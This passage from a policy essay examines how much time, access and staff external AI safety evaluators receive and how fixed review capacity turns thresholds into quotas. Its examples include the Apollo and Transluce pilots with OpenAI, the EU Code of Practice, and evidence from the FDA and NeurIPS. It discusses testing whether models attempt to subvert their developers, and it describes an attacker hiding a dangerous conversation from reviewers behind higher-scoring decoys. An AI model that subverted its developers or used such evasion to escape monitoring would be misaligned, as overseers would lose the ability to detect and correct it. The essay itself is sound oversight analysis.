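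Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December. The team can see raw chains of thought, selected unpublished OpenAI tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. The six weeks include the year-end holidays, so the team may have well under 30 working days.

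Under the agreement, Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This lets readers see which tests the limits prevented, though it doesn't give Transluce more access.

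Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At least one of the models it will examine is internal-only. If Transluce found a serious problem in that model alone, the Safety and Security Committee would receive the unredacted findings, but Transluce could not mention the problem in the public report. Readers therefore cannot infer from a clean public report that internal-only models, the ones that worry Apollo most, are free of serious problems. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

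### What Apollo can conclude from its pilot

Apollo's pilot is longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, which comes to roughly 500 working days between them. They would examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion.
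- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo Research selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers. Apollo may publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo considers the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the pilot.

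It has already used that right. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It was researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, who explicitly warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. They wrote in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

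Faisal reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also objected that Apollo was trying to influence a decision the two sides were still discussing, so Apollo may still get more access.

If Meinke's description is right and the access stays that narrow, Apollo could still find something important, because a single case in which training rewarded subversion would disprove the first claim. But if Apollo found no such case in one part of one model's training, it would learn little about the rest of that model's training, and even less about what models have done during internal use. Having six people work for four months can't make up for the narrow access, because Apollo can't find out what is in other records by spending more time on the ones it has.

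Other critics object to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. This seems right for an assessment of the company's procedures, though interviews matter less for a hacking benchmark.

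OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It is reasonable to start with a pilot, since OpenAI has to protect its secrets and nobody has much experience of running such a programme. But the assessors' access is still more limited than the "employee-like" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors, reached the same conclusion.

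### When a government delays the window

Developers don't always decide when testing can start. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with Britain's AISI until US authorities had tested them. The report concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model from American companies. Neither company had responded to Kelly's questions before publication.

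The request was for a delay, but because the testing window ends at launch, a delay can leave no time for testing. AISI could presumably test the public versions afterwards, as any customer could. Its findings could then lead to repairs or a withdrawal, but they could not affect the decision to release. Without special access, its testers would also lack the classifier labels and policy wording that helped them break GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards.

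### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the most detailed official text on evaluators' resources. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the Code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table summarises what signatories commit to giving the teams that evaluate their models.

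| Resource | What evaluation teams should receive | How specific the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the evaluations, given the risk, the method and how new the method is | Gives "at least 20 business days" as an example |
| Compute | Adequate budgets for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeat runs | No figure |
| Staff | Adequate staffing that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk | No headcount; suggested qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' relevant work |
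| Engineering | Adequate budgets and support, including for finding bugs and refusals that lower scores | No figure |
| Model access | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, internal activations, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | Depends on the evaluation and on security risks |
| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | Depends on the risk and the method |

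The Code therefore sets no fixed minimum of working days. The European Commission's text says that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most" risks and methods. A developer could in principle comply by allowing ten days if that were enough for a familiar, automated test, but 20 days would be too few for a new method that took 40 days to build and run. The example also doesn't specify when the period begins, although the period has to cover preparation and analysis as well as the tests.

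The Code gives no figure for compute, but it limits the developer's choice of budget. Evaluators must at least match the relevant attackers' ability to draw out what a model can do, and the Code mentions adjusting the compute used during a test as one way to do this. A hacking test capped at 2.5 million tokens would therefore be hard to defend if likely attackers could easily afford 50 million.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate time, access and other resources. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if they search early and still can't find anyone qualified. One search method the Code suggests is a public call open for 20 business days, which are separate from the 20 days for testing. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission, which helps address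 the concern about private test sets.

These commitments apply to the full risk assessment, which developers must complete at least before they put a model on the market. During development, the Code requires lighter tests at set trigger points, and these need not meet the standards in Appendix 3. Worrying results can lead to a deeper assessment. But a company could use a model internally for months, run only the lighter tests, and then give evaluators a generous 20 days before launch. In that case, the Code's rules on time and access would do little to address the early risks Apollo describes.

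### A fixed wait or a finished test

Another approach is to require a wait between training a model and using it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The legislation would also include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic has since introduced a 14-day wait before its own staff can use newly trained frontier models for research, according to EconoTimes.

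Both waits come before internal research use, so they would protect a period that testing before a public launch misses. But evaluators can use a wait for testing only if they have the model during it. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days. The five red-teamers in the earlier example need ten of those for set-up and analysis, which leaves 33 days, or about 1,300 hours, for attacks. If they received the model only for the last two weeks, set-up and analysis would take all ten working days and leave no time for attacks. A 14-day wait would leave them no time either, although a company's own staff may have their tools ready on the first day.

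Instead of waiting for a fixed minimum period, a developer could wait until evaluators have completed a stated set of tests. Suppose the five red-teamers must search a safeguard for 300 hours, which takes seven and a half days, plus their ten days of set-up and analysis. Without delays, they finish after 17.5 working days, so a fixed minimum of 20 days is slightly longer than necessary. But if the team loses access for five days, it needs 22.5 days. If the developer releases the model on day 20, the team will have searched for only 200 hours, which raises the chance that a weak safeguard gets a clean result from 22% to 37%. If the developer waits until the tests are complete, the team gets its 300 hours with or without the delay.

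Tying the wait to completed tests has its own weaknesses. Whoever writes the list of tests controls the length of the wait, and a developer in a hurry could write a short list. Evaluators who fall behind could hold up a safe model indefinitely. "Complete" also has to mean that the tests ran as planned, whether or not the model passed. A fixed date is easier for outsiders to check, and it gives evaluators time to follow up on unexpected findings with tests that weren't on the list.

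The two rules work better together, with the wait ending on whichever comes later:

earliest use = later of (end of the minimum wait, completion of the stated tests)

For routine tests that evaluators have run many times, the list alone may be enough. The minimum is more useful for a model with unfamiliar abilities, because evaluators may think of the most important test only after they have seen the model.

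A minimum testing period on its own can easily become the usual maximum. This happens when developers schedule the launch for the first permitted day and nobody outside the company can postpone it. Marketing staff then book the date, and evaluators learn that extensions are rare and start choosing tests that fit the minimum period. Eventually nobody plans longer evaluations, so they all finish on time.

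If nearly all windows ended on day 20, the minimum, that would be a warning sign but not proof, since 20 days might be enough for most tests. Releases that went ahead on that day while evaluators still had tests to finish would be stronger evidence. To detect tests that evaluators never planned, someone would have to ask them before each window what they would run with twice as long. Transluce has promised to publish its refused requests, which will provide some of this information for its pilot. A developer could provide the rest by publishing each window's start and end dates and the tests that evaluators left out.

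## Dividing a fixed number of reviews among many cases

A long testing window helps only the models that evaluators have time to test. A team that can do only a fixed number of reviews must also choose which cases to review, and a written threshold can then become a quota.

### How the cut-off moves

Suppose software scores conversations for signs of danger, and a company's policy says that staff should review every conversation above a certain score, the written bar. If the team can review K conversations and more than K are above the bar, it will sensibly start with the highest scores and stop when its places run out. A conversation then gets a review only if it scores above

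working cut-off = the higher of the written bar and the score that only K cases exceed

The written threshold stays the same, but the score a case needs to get reviewed rises when more cases arrive or when more of them look dangerous. The table shows this over three months for a team that can review 100 conversations a month.

| Month | Cases | Cases above the bar | Reviews | Share of cases reviewed |
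|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 | Top 10% |
| Busy, same mix | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 100 | Top 3.3% |
| Quiet, more dangerous mix | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 100 | Top 10% |

In the first month, the team reviews every conversation above the bar. In the second month, it misses two-thirds of the conversations it should review under its policy. A conversation at the 95th percentile of scores gets a review in the first month but not in the second, even though its score and the bar are the same.

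In the third month the caseload is back to 1,000, but a new jailbreak is circulating and three times as many conversations exceed the bar. If the share above each higher score has also tripled, a conversation that would have been in the top 5% in the first month is now only in the top 15%, so the team misses it again.

Even a team with enough staff for the average month will miss some cases in busier months. If each of 1,000 conversations a month has an independent 10% chance of exceeding the bar for review, an average of 100 will exceed it each month, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Averaged over busy and quiet months, a team that can review 100 would leave about four of these conversations unreviewed and about four review slots unused per month.

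### Limiting places or limiting false alarms

A capacity limit fixes how many cases a team selects. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2021), a statistical study of rankings, compares this with a limit on false discoveries, which lets the number of selections vary. A false discovery is a selected case that doesn't belong in the group the team is looking for.

Suppose that in the busy month the 100 highest-scoring conversations include 20 false alarms, the next 100 include 50, and the next 100 include 80. If the team allows at most 35% of its selections to be false alarms, it can select the first 200 conversations, which include 70 false alarms. In a month with 1,000 conversations and the same mix, it would select about 67. The cut-off score is the same in both months because it depends on the mix of cases, not their number. Many harmless conversations with high scores would still raise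 the cut-off, so this isn't a pure threshold rule.

Gu and Koenker prove that a team with both limits misses the fewest deserving cases by applying whichever cut-off is stricter. In the example, a team with 100 places would run out in the busy month, but in the quiet month it would reach the false-discovery limit first and leave 33 places empty. Capacity is the tighter limit when scores are accurate, but noise makes the team more likely to reach the false-discovery limit first.

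Noise in the scores can lead to many wrong selections. Gu and Koenker consider selecting the top 10% by score when true merit and measurement error follow bell curves with equal variance. Just over half of the cases selected are not truly in the top 10%, even if the selector knows both curves exactly. When the variance of merit is five times that of the error, the proportion falls to about 30%, and most of the wrong selections are close to the true cut-off. The calculation compares each case with the rest of the pool, which suits a league table of hospitals. A safety team usually cares about a fixed level of danger, so the figures illustrate the effect of noise but don't predict the team's error rate.

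A false-discovery limit makes more sense for banning accounts than for choosing which conversations to read, because banning an innocent user does real harm, while reading a harmless conversation wastes only a few minutes. Skipping a conversation about a planned attack could be much worse than either, so a team with spare review capacity should usually use it, even if most of the extra conversations turn out to be false alarms.

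The ranking criterion also affects how many of the most important cases are found. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, 5% of cases are far better than the rest, and some measurements are noisier than others. Ranking cases by the probability that their true value was above zero found 39% of the best cases. Ranking them by the probability that they were in the top 5% found 69%, under the same limits on places and false discoveries. By analogy, a safety team with few places should rank conversations by the probability that they are seriously dangerous. If it ranks them by the probability that they break any rule, obvious but minor violations may fill most of the places.

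### Setting the threshold to suit the number of places

Software often prompts people to ask for a place but doesn't control who gets one, and other people ask without a prompt. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) work out how many people such software should flag when places are scarce.

In their example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of requesting a service unprompted and a 60% chance if the software flags them. Their need for the service is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the software ranks them perfectly, and the provider picks at random if too many ask. With 40 places, the best policy is to flag the 60 people with the greatest need, which produces 40 requests on average. With ten places, the best policy is to flag only the top 30. Always flagging the top 40 would leave about ten places empty when there are 40, and would bring in too many lower-need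 requests when there are ten, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalization.

Flagging 30 people for only ten places helps those places go to people with greater need. If the software flagged nobody, about ten people would ask anyway and fill every place, but their average need would be only 0.5. Flagging the top 30 produces about 25 requests, most of them from people with high need, and raises the average need of those served to 0.71. In general, Chan and colleagues find that the best policy uses whichever of two thresholds flags more people, the one that just fills the places or the one that gets the most value from each place.

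They also simulated a sepsis alert system, using data from 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant could check on only a limited number of patients per shift. Commonly used alert thresholds gave up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. Which model was better also depended on how the hospital would use it. One model was slightly less accurate than its rival by the usual measure, but did up to 22.8% better when each used its best threshold.

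An AI company's review queue has the same problem if reviewers take software flags and reports from users and staff together, in order of arrival. Ranking the whole queue by danger would remove most of the crowding out. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, flagging everyone could be best if the provider gave every place to the highest-scoring requests. A safety team that works in order of arrival should therefore probably start ranking cases by danger before it fine-tunes its threshold.

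Adjusting the flagging threshold to match capacity makes good use of limited reviews but can hide a staff shortage. If a company loses half its reviewers and raises the threshold until the rest can keep up, its records will show half as many conversations needing review and no backlog. The company should therefore record both the fixed score above which a conversation needs review and the score above which conversations were actually reviewed.

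### Spreading a testing budget across levels of danger

Evaluators divide their budgets among tests as well as among models. In Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, the tests lie on a scale of danger from 0 to 10, with a capability threshold at 5. Each level has a detection rate, which is higher when evaluators put more effort into testing for it. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test demonstrates. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because the simulations have no false alarms. The chance that it is no higher than some level y is

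exp(−sum of the detection rates between y and the model's true level)

This is the formula for a clean search, exp(−rH), with levels of danger in place of hours.

Bova and colleagues compare a strong testing programme with one with a quarter of its detection rate. They then make the rate drop sharply above level 6 in both, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The table shows delays as the average number of levels that models climb past the threshold before a test detects the crossing.

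| Testing effort | Strong: chance of never detecting the crossing | Strong: delay if detected | Weak: chance of never detecting the crossing | Weak: delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even across all levels | Almost zero | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Sharply lower above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |

Rates of 0.5 per level up to level 6 and 0.1 per level after that reproduce the 40%, because they add up to 0.9 between the threshold and level 10, and exp(−0.9) is about 0.41. The average delay leaves out crossings that the weak programme never detects, which is the only reason it falls from 1.5 levels to 1.27 when the programme's testing gets worse. A report on testing delays should therefore also give the number of misses, although evaluators may not learn about a miss until something goes wrong.

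When testing is spread evenly, the estimate of danger settles at a roughly constant distance below the true value. Once testing drops off, the gap grows quickly. Putting nearly all the effort above level 6 doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate is far too low by the time models reach the threshold, and detection comes about one level later. If the threshold is well inside the poorly tested range, even the strong programme has more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing.

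In the most worrying simulation, spending on new tests starts high and falls as competition between developers increases. The estimates become more accurate at first, because the early tests still cover the new models, but they become badly wrong just past the threshold. By then, the evaluators' good record might have persuaded people that the dangers were well understood.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. The error grows if all the tests are near the frontier, and testing only at a distant threshold gives little warning that models are approaching it. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say detection rates are hard to work out from real evaluations. The simulations are a good argument against leaving gaps in testing for severe dangers, but an evaluator can't use them to decide how much of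 the budget to put there.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) describes a later simulation that uses real data on test costs. It finds that when a task would take a human twice as long, running it on a model typically costs about twice as much, so the longest tasks use most of the budget. If a test suite is spread evenly over ten doublings of task length, dropping the longest tenth of the range saves about half the budget. That makes the longest tasks tempting to cut, even though they may be the most relevant to a capability threshold.

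Bova simulated quarterly tests from 2025 to 2030, with a threshold at a time horizon of roughly two weeks. When money ran short, the simulated evaluators dropped the hardest tasks first. If they added up success rates with more weight on harder tasks, budget cuts delayed their detection that a model had crossed the threshold, and often prevented it. If they fitted a time horizon, as METR does, they still detected the crossing on time under large cuts.

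The weighted score does badly because it gives no credit for tasks that nobody ran. A fitted time horizon can use results on easier tasks to estimate success on harder ones. But the simulated models followed the same kind of curve that the method fits, an advantage it may not have in practice. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data suggests that real tasks are less regular. A fitted horizon is a sensible fallback when money is short, but evaluators should still run some of the hardest tasks.

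### Bug reports, flagged users and untested models

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, such as new jailbreaks. Suppose a company's staff can check 40 reports a week and 120 arrive. If they check reports in order of arrival, a serious one may wait behind dozens of trivial ones, which AI makes easy to write. If they rank reports by the sender's claimed severity, senders will learn to call everything critical. A better approach is to rerun each reported jailbreak automatically and rank it by how many harmful requests it gets the model to answer, although this would undervalue flaws that are hard to reproduce. A company that says its bounty turned up no universal jailbreaks should also say how many reports it hasn't checked, since any of them might describe one.

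If a team reviewing flagged conversations reads only the 100 highest-scoring ones, an attacker can hide a dangerous conversation by starting 100 others that score higher. A fixed score threshold would still select the dangerous conversation for review, though it might wait a long time. Ranking accounts instead of conversations makes this tactic harder, because all the decoys from one account then take up only one place.

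Public bodies face a similar problem when they choose which models to test. Suppose an institute can test four models a quarter and always picks the four most capable. As models improve, the fifth-best model this quarter may be more dangerous than the best model a year ago, but the institute will skip it even though it tested last year's model. If the institute instead tested every model above a fixed level of ability, its workload would grow each year. By picking only the most capable models, it could also miss a slightly weaker model with poor safeguards, which an attacker might prefer.

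Outsiders can't tell which kind of rule a public body uses unless it publishes the rule. Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the Trump administration had not released its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models were covered. If a model went untested, the public couldn't know whether it was below a threshold or was passed over so that another model could be tested.

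### When applications outrun the regulator

Proposals in Congress could create such a queue. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

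Suppose a regulator receives six applications a month, but its staff have only 1,200 hours a month, enough for four reviews of 300 hours each. Without more staff, the regulator can let the queue grow, review each model less deeply or review fewer models. Patent offices, medicines regulators, inspectorates and academic conferences have all faced similar shortages.

If the regulator lets the queue grow, 24 models will be waiting after a year, and a new applicant will wait six months. Much of the harm from these delays falls on developers of safe models. By the time the regulator approves a model, its developer may have a better one, which has to join the back of the queue. Developers may also apply early with unfinished models to hold a place. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before release, so a delay wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using the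 model internally.

The queue is much less safe if the law requires automatic approval when the regulator misses a deadline. If the deadline were three months, the regulator in the example would start missing it after about six months. From then on, two of every six models would pass without a completed review.

If the regulator instead gives every model 200 hours, nobody has to wait, but each review is more likely to miss a flaw. Suppose each of the six models has one flaw, which takes an average of 200 hours to find, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour of searching. Reviewing all six models for 200 hours each would catch 3.8 flaws on average. Reviewing only four, for 300 hours each, would catch 3.1 and leave two models with no review at all. Spreading the hours evenly does better here because the first hours spent on a model are more likely to find a flaw than extra hours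 on a model that staff have already searched.

That advantage disappears if staff need time to learn how each model works. If reviewers find nothing in the first 100 hours of every review, four long reviews catch 2.5 flawed models on average and six short ones catch 2.4. With a longer set-up time, or good advance information about which models are risky, reviewing fewer models would be clearly better. The regulator would then need to say what happens to the others. If it approves them based on the developers' own tests, only a fixed number of models would get independent review, and an "approved" label would mean different things for different models.

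Independent verifiers could ease the shortage by hiring as demand grows, but they would recruit from the same small pool of skilled testers as developers and the government. Developers that choose their own verifiers may also prefer the fastest ones. Demand for outside reviewers may rise soon. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

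### Keeping track of cases that nobody reviewed

A team can set aside some of its reviews for a random sample of the cases below its cut-off, to estimate how many dangerous ones it is missing. In the busy month with 300 conversations above the bar, it could review the top 80 and draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 220. If five of those 20 were dangerous, the team would estimate that about 55 of the 220 were. That estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 20 to 110. With sampling, an attacker also can't be sure of escaping review by staying below the cut-off.

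The drawback is that the conversations ranked 81st to 100th lose their guaranteed reviews, and they are probably more dangerous than the ones that replace them. Each of the 220 has only a 9% chance of a review, so sampling can measure the problem but does little to fix it. A sample of 20 will usually miss very rare dangers. A regulator that has to skip two models a month would learn little about untested models in general by choosing at random, but developers could no longer count on being skipped.

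Reserve staff work well for small peaks. In the example with an average of 100 conversations above the bar, 20 extra places would be enough in all but one or two months out of 100, provided the cases were independent. But a month with 300 conversations would need 200 extra places, and most of those reviewers would have nothing urgent to do in other months. They could check random samples or build new tests, but the company would still have to pay them and keep their training up to date. If the caseload stays at 300, the company needs permanent staff.

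The remaining option is to count every unreviewed case as unresolved. Suppose the team reviews 100 of the 300 conversations and finds that 70 are harmless. Then between 70 and 270 of the 300 were harmless, or 23% to 90%. The team shouldn't report that 70% of the conversations above the bar were harmless, because it chose the highest-scoring ones to review. A model awaiting approval that is still "unresolved" has not received a safety pass, however long its review has been pending.

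This takes almost no reviewer time, and the other two remedies depend on it, because a team needs a list of unreviewed cases to draw a sample or to work out how many reserve staff it needs. The drawbacks depend on how the team handles cases while they are unresolved. Restricting every account in the backlog would punish innocent users, but leaving them all open could let an attack go ahead. Holding back every unresolved model would delay safe ones, although it would give developers a reason to pay for more testing capacity.

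A manager under pressure to reduce the number of unresolved cases might close them after a quick glance, or raise the threshold for review so that fewer cases qualify. Publishing the threshold, the number of cases above it and the average time per review would make both practices easier to detect.

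## Checking whether a threshold has become a quota

Outsiders can't tell from a developer's published threshold how the developer decided which models passed. To find out, an auditor has to examine those decisions and the cases the developer never decided.

The most direct check is whether a verdict would have been different without the other cases. Auditors often can't determine that, so they also need indirect signs of a shortage of testing capacity. Decisions may bunch before deadlines, reviewers may spend less time on each case, verdicts may vary over the working day, or the pass rate may stay suspiciously steady while the cases change. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, and much of the evidence on how to tell whether a shortage is the cause comes from conferences, drug regulators, patent offices and restaurant inspections.

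### Removing the other cases

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, had a public dispute about this in 2025. Its reviewers score each paper, area chairs make recommendations, senior area chairs oversee them, and programme chairs are responsible for the final list. That September, *When Acceptance Isn’t Enough*, a forum post by Sylvia, collected complaints that the conference was rejecting good papers because its venues were too small. One anonymous senior area chair said that about 400 papers were "outright rejected" after reviewers and area chairs had approved them. The post also quotes an estimate that 300 to 400 recommended papers would have to be rejected.

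If those reports are right, the conference used a quota, because the rejected papers would have been accepted if fewer good papers had been submitted. But the reports are second-hand, and their main source is anonymous.

The NeurIPS programme chairs replied in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that they had accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.52%), well below the number the venues could hold. They wrote that space "ultimately played a negligible role compared to scientific merit", though they agreed that they had to keep it in mind and had discussed it with the senior area chairs. They also confirmed that they had rejected some highly rated papers, but said this happened when area chairs found serious problems that the reviewers had missed.

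Both accounts could be partly true. Because the conference ended up with room to spare, accepting the last paper didn't force out another. But area chairs who expected a shortage might have rejected more papers than necessary. Neither the final total nor the acceptance rate can show whether they did, since another 400 papers would have raised the rate only from 24.5% to 26.4%.

To settle the dispute, an auditor would need the recommendation on each paper from before anyone mentioned space, the final decision, and the reason for any change. Several hundred reversals explained only by competition from other papers would point to a quota, while reversals attributed to specific errors would support the chairs. The auditor could also give some of the reversed papers to new reviewers who don't know how many places there were.

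Even those records could miss a quota that affects the recommendations themselves. *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing* (Popov, 2025) models a journal whose referees have also submitted papers. If the journal has room for everyone, referees do best by reporting honestly. If it has two places for five authors, a referee who recommends a rival's good paper may lose a place, so some referees will reject papers they know are good. The editor then receives few recommendations beyond the number of places, and so has few to reverse. This theoretical result doesn't show how often referees behave this way. An auditor could look for it by comparing referees who have a paper in the competition with referees who don't. An AI company would have the same problem if the heads of product teams judged one another's models while competing for the same launch slot.

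Some organisations avoid the ambiguity by deciding first which candidates are good enough, then separately which of those to accept. Popov notes that Britain's BA/Leverhulme grant scheme draws lots among the proposals that exceed a quality threshold. Its records can therefore show whether a rejected proposal missed the threshold or lost the draw.

### Decisions that bunch before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide on applications by set deadlines. The deadline is now ten months for most drugs and six months for urgently needed "priority" drugs. The agency risks losing fee income if it misses too many deadlines. The deadlines sped up reviews, and the average time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under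 Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons or receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Their first figures were 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the rest. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter acknowledged missing four or five black box warnings, though he said the agency's own records had also missed some. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others, all approved between 1993 and 2005.

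Those percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few drugs, a handful of corrections reduced the ratio between the groups from more than four to about three. An AI developer will have far fewer models than the FDA has drugs, so an auditor should expect one or two disputed cases to matter even more.

The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals is much stronger. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. After the six-month deadline took effect, that chance was about eight times as high for a priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was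 no such peak before the deadlines.

For ordinary drugs, the first deadline was 12 months, and approvals peaked in the twelfth month. In 1997 the deadline changed to ten months, and approvals then peaked in the tenth month. The difficulty of the drugs can't explain why the peak moved with the deadline, even if difficult drugs naturally take about a year to review.

Carpenter and colleagues also studied the later safety of 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, who was an economist at the FDA, disputed this finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reanalysed the question with corrected data and more possible confounders, and called the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". One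 plausible confounder is the complexity of the drug, since complicated drugs may be more dangerous and may also take longer to review, so that more of them are still waiting when the deadline comes.

Later studies also disagree about whether drugs approved near the deadline have more safety problems. RAPS, a society for medical regulation professionals, reported on a study by FDA officials of more than 200 drugs, of which 11 later left the market for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings. The officials couldn't predict either outcome from how close to the deadline the approval came. But Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that a study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 did find more safety problems after near-deadline approvals. That study's broader measure may explain part of the disagreement, since 59 of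 its 123 safety events were FDA safety communications, which the officials' study didn't count.

An auditor should therefore treat bunching and lower standards as separate findings. Bunching before a deadline is good evidence that the deadline affects when people decide. To show that it also affects what they decide, the auditor needs to know how difficult the cases were and how they turned out later.

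The auditor also needs records of the refusals. Carpenter and colleagues included only approved drugs, partly because the FDA's data on the others were incomplete. If approvals and refusals both bunch before a deadline, reviewers may just be finishing their work on time. If only approvals do, reviewers are more likely to be approving doubtful cases. An AI developer has records of both and could easily make this comparison.

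Some of the dates that matter won't appear in any policy. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with about 8.3% if approvals had been spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the US but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the US or Europe. Formal targets don't explain this pattern. The FDA, for example, reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September, so a push to raise the annual total should have produced a peak then. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to finish pending work before the holidays and the end of the year.

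Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of harm afterwards, even when the researchers compared drugs for the same kinds of disease. Like the earlier studies, this one is limited because the researchers couldn't see when regulators rejected a drug. The researchers also point out that rushing isn't necessarily bad for patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious. For an AI company, the equivalent dates might be the end of a quarter, a developer conference or a rival's launch. An auditor who checked only the deadlines in the safety policy would miss these dates.

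### Less time for each case

Patent examiners provide the best evidence on what happens when reviewers have less time. In the US, an examiner's time allowance shrinks by 10–15% with each promotion, because senior staff are expected to work faster. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study how review time affects the granting of patents in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, which covers about 1.16 million applications handled by some 9,000 examiners.

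The design deals with two obvious confounders. Senior examiners might be more lenient people, so the researchers compared each examiner before and after promotion. Senior examiners might also receive better applications, but supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field.

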